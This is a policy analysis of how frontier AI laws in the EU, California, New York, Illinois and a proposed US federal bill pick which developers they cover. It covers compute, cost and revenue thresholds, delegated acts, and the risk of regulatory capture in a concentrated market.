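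Under the FRONTIER Act, a report could lead the federal government to suspend an AI model. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. A longer suspension would require a new finding, and the developer could demand a quick hearing and go to court. In exchange, the bill would bar states from setting their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, although state attorneys general could ask to receive the federal reports.

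Regulators have no equivalent way to get information about the market. Competition authorities can sue a company that shuts out its rivals, but the safety laws would not require anyone to give them the evidence early. The one exception is the list of large developers and their owners, which a regulator could use to decide when a new study of contracts is worth the year it takes.

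## Would today's frontier AI rules still work if the market changed?

A reporting law informs regulators only about the companies it covers. Lawmakers have used four tests to choose those companies, and each relies on a guess about market structure.

| Test | Example | What has to be true for it to work | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations in the EU, 10²⁶ in California, New York and Illinois | The most capable models need the largest training runs, which few companies can afford | Developers reach the same level with less training |
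| Training cost | $100 million in California's vetoed SB 1047 | Dangerous models stay expensive | Followers copy them cheaply |
| Revenue | $500 million a year in the same three states | The leading developers already have many paying customers | A laboratory lives on investors' money or gives its models away |
| Designation by a regulator | The European Commission's power to name a model | Officials can watch every serious developer | There are too many developers to watch |

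A compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the amount of calculation used to train a model, has clear advantages. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the cutoff automatically exempts small developers because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that these runs also needed so many chips and so much energy that officials could track who was planning one and roughly predict what the model would be able to do.

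Those advantages shrink if capability comes from something other than training computation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better when it uses more computation to answer each question. That computation doesn't count toward its training total. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) doubt that training the smaller o1-mini took anywhere near 10²⁶ operations, although it beat many larger models at coding. They add that dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one.

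The European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces, include the model's parameters, data, training compute and reach. The AI Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Companies that rent out a model have registered users, but far more businesses can use an open-weight model without registering.

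Designation can also leave companies uncertain. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". If so, a developer can't know in advance whether its next model will be blocked.

### The model that SB 1047 would have missed

SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. A covered model had to use more than 10²⁶ operations in training. Critics objected that computing keeps getting cheaper, so ordinary models would eventually cross that line. The bill's sponsors therefore added a second condition, that the computing cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

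Three months later DeepSeek released V3. Its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.58 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 3 per cent of the Californian threshold and a third of the European one. V3's training cost and computing power were both too low for the bill to have covered it.

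As training costs fell, a model could also have met the compute condition without meeting the cost condition. At V3's cost per operation, 10²⁶ operations would have cost about $160 million. If that cost fell by 30 per cent a year, the same run would cost about $80 million two years later, and the bill would no longer cover its developer.

DeepSeek's figure leaves out most of what the company spent. It excludes salaries, chip purchases and, according to the company's technical report, earlier research and experiments. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the chips it reportedly owned would have cost about $1 billion. SB 1047 would have left out the same things, because it priced only the computing for the training run, at cloud market rates, so a company could have spent heavily overall and still produced a model that counted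 as cheap under the bill.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing coverage on the developer rather than the model. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It is unclear whether DeepSeek would have been covered in 2024, since it had bought its chips over several years.

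Their main reason is that some dangers come from a company's conduct. A developer may let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its systems, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. The Hugging Face attack supports this, because it began in one of OpenAI's own tests rather than in a product on sale. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure of internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. This seldom happens to a medicine already on sale.

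A company-based rule also avoids some difficult decisions about what computing to count. Under a compute threshold, lawmakers have to decide whether to include failed runs that engineers restart, learning that continues after release, and the computing that generates artificial training data. The EU counts the computing used to generate artificial data. California's *SB 53* counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention artificial data. If a developer spent 9 × 10²⁵ operations on training and 2 × 10²⁵ on generating data, the model would pass 10²⁶ only if both counted. Lawmakers who regulate the company can require it to report new capabilities at regular intervals, however it divides its work into models.

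*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Rishi Bommasani, Scott Singer and colleagues, took the opposite view, judging generic developer-level thresholds undesirable in the current market. Newsom had made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones and that the bill could give the public false confidence. His objection applies at least as strongly to a rule that covers only big spenders.

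Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of this. Their approach wouldn't cover dangerous capabilities that spread to many companies behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer to that. They worry less about companies splitting their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the spending threshold, because courts already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and this would be obvious with so few frontier developers. That reply works only while there are few developers.

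A company's spending is a better guide than its revenue to whether it might build the next leading model. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A developer without revenue falls outside the main duties in all three states, although California still requires incident reports from any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act would also exclude it, because the bill covers only developers with both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending.

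Banking also shows how a size test can fail. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for automatically applying stricter federal standards to a bank from $50 billion of assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $209 billion of assets when it began to fail. It collapsed in March 2023, and the government guaranteed all its deposits to prevent runs on other banks. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers, its own supervisors and the lighter rules that followed the 2018 law. AI developers can grow much faster than banks. Because California counts the previous calendar year's revenue, a developer could grow very quickly for a year before its main duties began.

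### What Europe can change without a new law

EU lawmakers expected the AI Act's thresholds to become outdated, so they gave the European Commission power to amend parts of the Act by delegated act. A delegated act takes effect without a new law unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the compute threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also change the criteria for designating a model and the list of high-risk uses.

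Under *Article 7*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission can add high-risk uses only within the areas already on the list, such as employment. The Commission may also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that overall protection doesn't fall. New areas, new prohibitions and changes to core definitions such as "AI system" need full legislation.

Under the European Commission's *Article 97*, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object and can extend that by another three. The Commission's power to adopt such acts runs for five years from August 2024. Unlike a power with a sunset clause, it then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it.

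Full legislation can be nearly as quick as a delegated act. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). In those eight months, lawmakers rewrote the definition of a "safety component", which the Commission couldn't have done alone. They faced a deadline because many high-risk rules would otherwise have started that August. A delegated act needs time for drafting and consultation before the objection period, so it may save only a few months. Its clearer advantage is that it doesn't reopen the rest of the law to lobbying.

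The Commission hadn't changed the compute threshold by 27 July 2026, although Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025. The Act sets no date for reviewing the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, notes that the Act also contains a more durable test, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. That definition changes as the frontier advances, and exceeding the fixed threshold creates only a presumption that a developer can contest, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

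Scheduled reviews cover other parts of the Act more closely. Under *Article 112*, the European Commission must check the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year. A report on supervision is due by August 2028, a general review by August 2029 and an assessment of enforcement by August 2031. The 2028 report must state how many companies have entered the market and how many of them are small. It does not have to count the companies that left or estimate market shares, so it could record many new entrants without showing that two firms dominate the market.

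Lawmakers have already bypassed this review schedule, when the Omnibus banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, supports the ban's aim but criticises lawmakers for rushing it in when Article 112 already provided a process. A review would have ended in a legislative proposal anyway, so skipping it sacrificed little legal protection, but lawmakers missed an organised look at the evidence.

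### Fourteen questions about eight laws

In *Adaptive Regulation*, Schrepel (2026) tested eight recent EU digital laws, including the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act on large platforms and the Chips Act, against fourteen criteria for how well they can change. The criteria cover whether regulators must monitor a law's effects, what triggers a review, which parts can change and how, and whether anyone is responsible for learning from experience.

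About 75 per cent of the laws require monitoring, according to *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025), a shorter version of the study. But six of the eight let the Commission decide whether to act on the results, using phrases such as "where appropriate". In all eight, only the Commission can start a revision. Member states and national agencies, which see many problems first, can only advise.

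The AI Act is better equipped to adapt than most frontier AI rules. It creates a board of national representatives that can recommend amendments, and it lists some of the evidence that reviews must consider. The shorter version is too harsh in describing the Commission as able to add high-risk uses but not remove them, because the Commission can do both.

Schrepel measured what the laws provide for, which may differ from what officials do. McCray and colleagues found that many American promises of review led to nothing, while the NIH revised its DNA guidelines every few months without real-time data or automatic triggers. But the NIH let anyone propose an amendment, which the EU laws don't allow. That makes the Commission's monopoly the most worrying of Schrepel's findings. He would let member states representing at least 35 per cent of the EU's population demand a review.

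One argument for the Commission's discretion is that companies need to know where they stand. If a compute threshold fell automatically whenever training became twice as efficient, a developer could start a six-month run below the threshold and finish above it. Officials with discretion can wait, or disregard a misleading statistic.

Schrepel replies that European courts require people to be able to know their obligations, but that those obligations can still change. Companies can predict a review more easily if the law states what will trigger it than if the Commission decides when to hold one. He compares this with traffic lights in Amsterdam that respond to waiting cyclists without confusing them. The comparison is weak because a developer has to know the rules months ahead, while a cyclist needs to know only what colour the light is now.

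The law could give both sides most of what they want by separating the review of a threshold from any change to it. When a fixed indicator is reached, the law could require the Commission to review the threshold by a certain date and publish its reasons for keeping or changing it, as Schrepel also proposes. Any new threshold could apply only to training runs that start after a notice period.

### Thresholds in state law

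California's SB 53 sets its thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in the statute itself. By January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must reassess the definitions and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. SB 53 took about nine months from introduction to signature and another three to come into force. The vetoed SB 1047 would have been easier to update, because a state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, though not the $100 million threshold.

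New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act based on $100 million of computing costs, then switched to California's revenue test before the law was final. Illinois uses the same revenue threshold. The shared threshold simplifies compliance for now, but each legislature can amend its law at its own pace. The Center for Data Innovation warns that the definitions may diverge, and wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks.

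A definition based on what a model can do would track danger more closely than a count of operations does. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that it would give developers a reason not to investigate their models' abilities, since discovering a dangerous one would make a company subject to the law. Comparing models on standard outside tests would reduce this problem, but only for dangers that people know how to test for.

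A federal agency that updates thresholds would face legal limits too. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses two changes in how American courts treat agencies. Courts no longer give agencies the deference that the FCC relied on in its net neutrality cases, and they require clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. Congress would need to state plainly that the agency may change the thresholds.

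### Three futures, the same rules

The table applies the current EU and state rules to the three futures described at the start. The entries are judgements, since no regulator has done this analysis.

| Future | Whom the EU covers | Whom the states cover | What regulators would see | Who could close the gaps, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few integrated firms | All of them | All of them, counting revenue across affiliated companies | Risk plans and serious incidents at every leading developer, but little about how they treat rivals | Coverage is adequate. Duties towards rivals would need new laws or antitrust cases, which take years |
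| Contested oligopoly | The leaders and a growing number of followers | Developers with large revenue | In Europe, perhaps more files than officials can study. In the states, little about the laboratory that leads next | The Commission, within three to six months of adopting a delegated act. State legislatures, in about a year |
| Widely copied open-weight models | Original developers above 10²⁵ operations | Original developers with large revenue | The model as released, but not the altered copies | The EU's lawmakers, in eight months at best, or state legislatures, in about a year, because the rules would need a new target |

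The rules fit the first future best. In the third, almost everyone who modifies a model would escape them. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a third is about as much compute as DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch.

The Omnibus also divided supervision in a way that suits integrated companies. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU's AI Office alone supervises most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, while national authorities generally supervise products that one company builds on another's model. A single office will therefore oversee most of the important products if a few integrated firms win, but if open-weight models spread, the work will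 be shared among 27 countries, some with little experience of it.

### Can the rules change the market?

Compliance costs can affect which of these futures comes about because they burden small companies most. To use invented numbers, if following a frontier law cost $10 million a year, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend half of it on compliance. Exempting the start-up therefore also protects the competition it provides.

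The exemption makes a company's costs jump at the threshold. A company whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million would add $2 million in sales and $10 million in costs. One that expects to double in size next year will ignore this, but one that is barely growing may choose to stay below the threshold. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, found many French companies clustered just below 50 employees, the size at which a set of labour rules begins. Duties that rise gradually with size would weaken the incentive to stay small.

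The EU's compute threshold offers less protection because it doesn't account for company size. At V3's cost per operation, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $16 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The threshold once covered only the largest companies, but it will cover smaller and smaller ones unless the Commission raises it.

Customers may favour large suppliers even when the law exempts small ones. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent in the week after enforcement of the EU's data protection law began in 2018. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. A hospital choosing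 an AI model might similarly prefer a developer with a published risk plan and a yearly audit. Small developers could volunteer for the same checks if they could afford them.

On this evidence, today's frontier laws alone are unlikely to entrench the leading companies, because the duties are light and the state laws spare small companies. Mandatory approval before release would be much more likely to entrench them.

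A concentrated industry is easier to supervise in some ways. Officials have fewer companies to visit, and each has the staff to answer their questions. But officials depend more on each company for information, and a company with a large market has more to gain from influencing them. Boeing is one of two companies that make most of the world's large airliners, and the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. After two crashes that killed 346 people, a congressional committee's 2020 report criticised the conflicts of interest this created. Regulators in China and Europe grounded the plane before the American agency did.

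That sequence is a reason to have several independent supervisors when an industry has only a few firms. Europe and the United States may be moving the other way. The Omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive authority over most products of integrated developers, and the federal bills would displace some state oversight. Under the Omnibus, national authorities can still ask the AI Office to examine a suspected breach, and it must say within four months whether it will act. If it declines, they can't act themselves.

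Industry self-regulation would raise the same issue. The Trump administration is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, whose rules would be legally binding on every frontier developer. Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that careful design can address the risk of capture, for instance through a supervising agency and appeals to federal courts. The usual model is FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. The Cato Institute says it keeps pace with its industry and draws on the industry's expertise. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms with differing interests, and no single firm provides much of its budget. An AI body might have five members. If they shared its costs equally, each would provide a fifth of its income, and each would know which of its rules the other four disliked.
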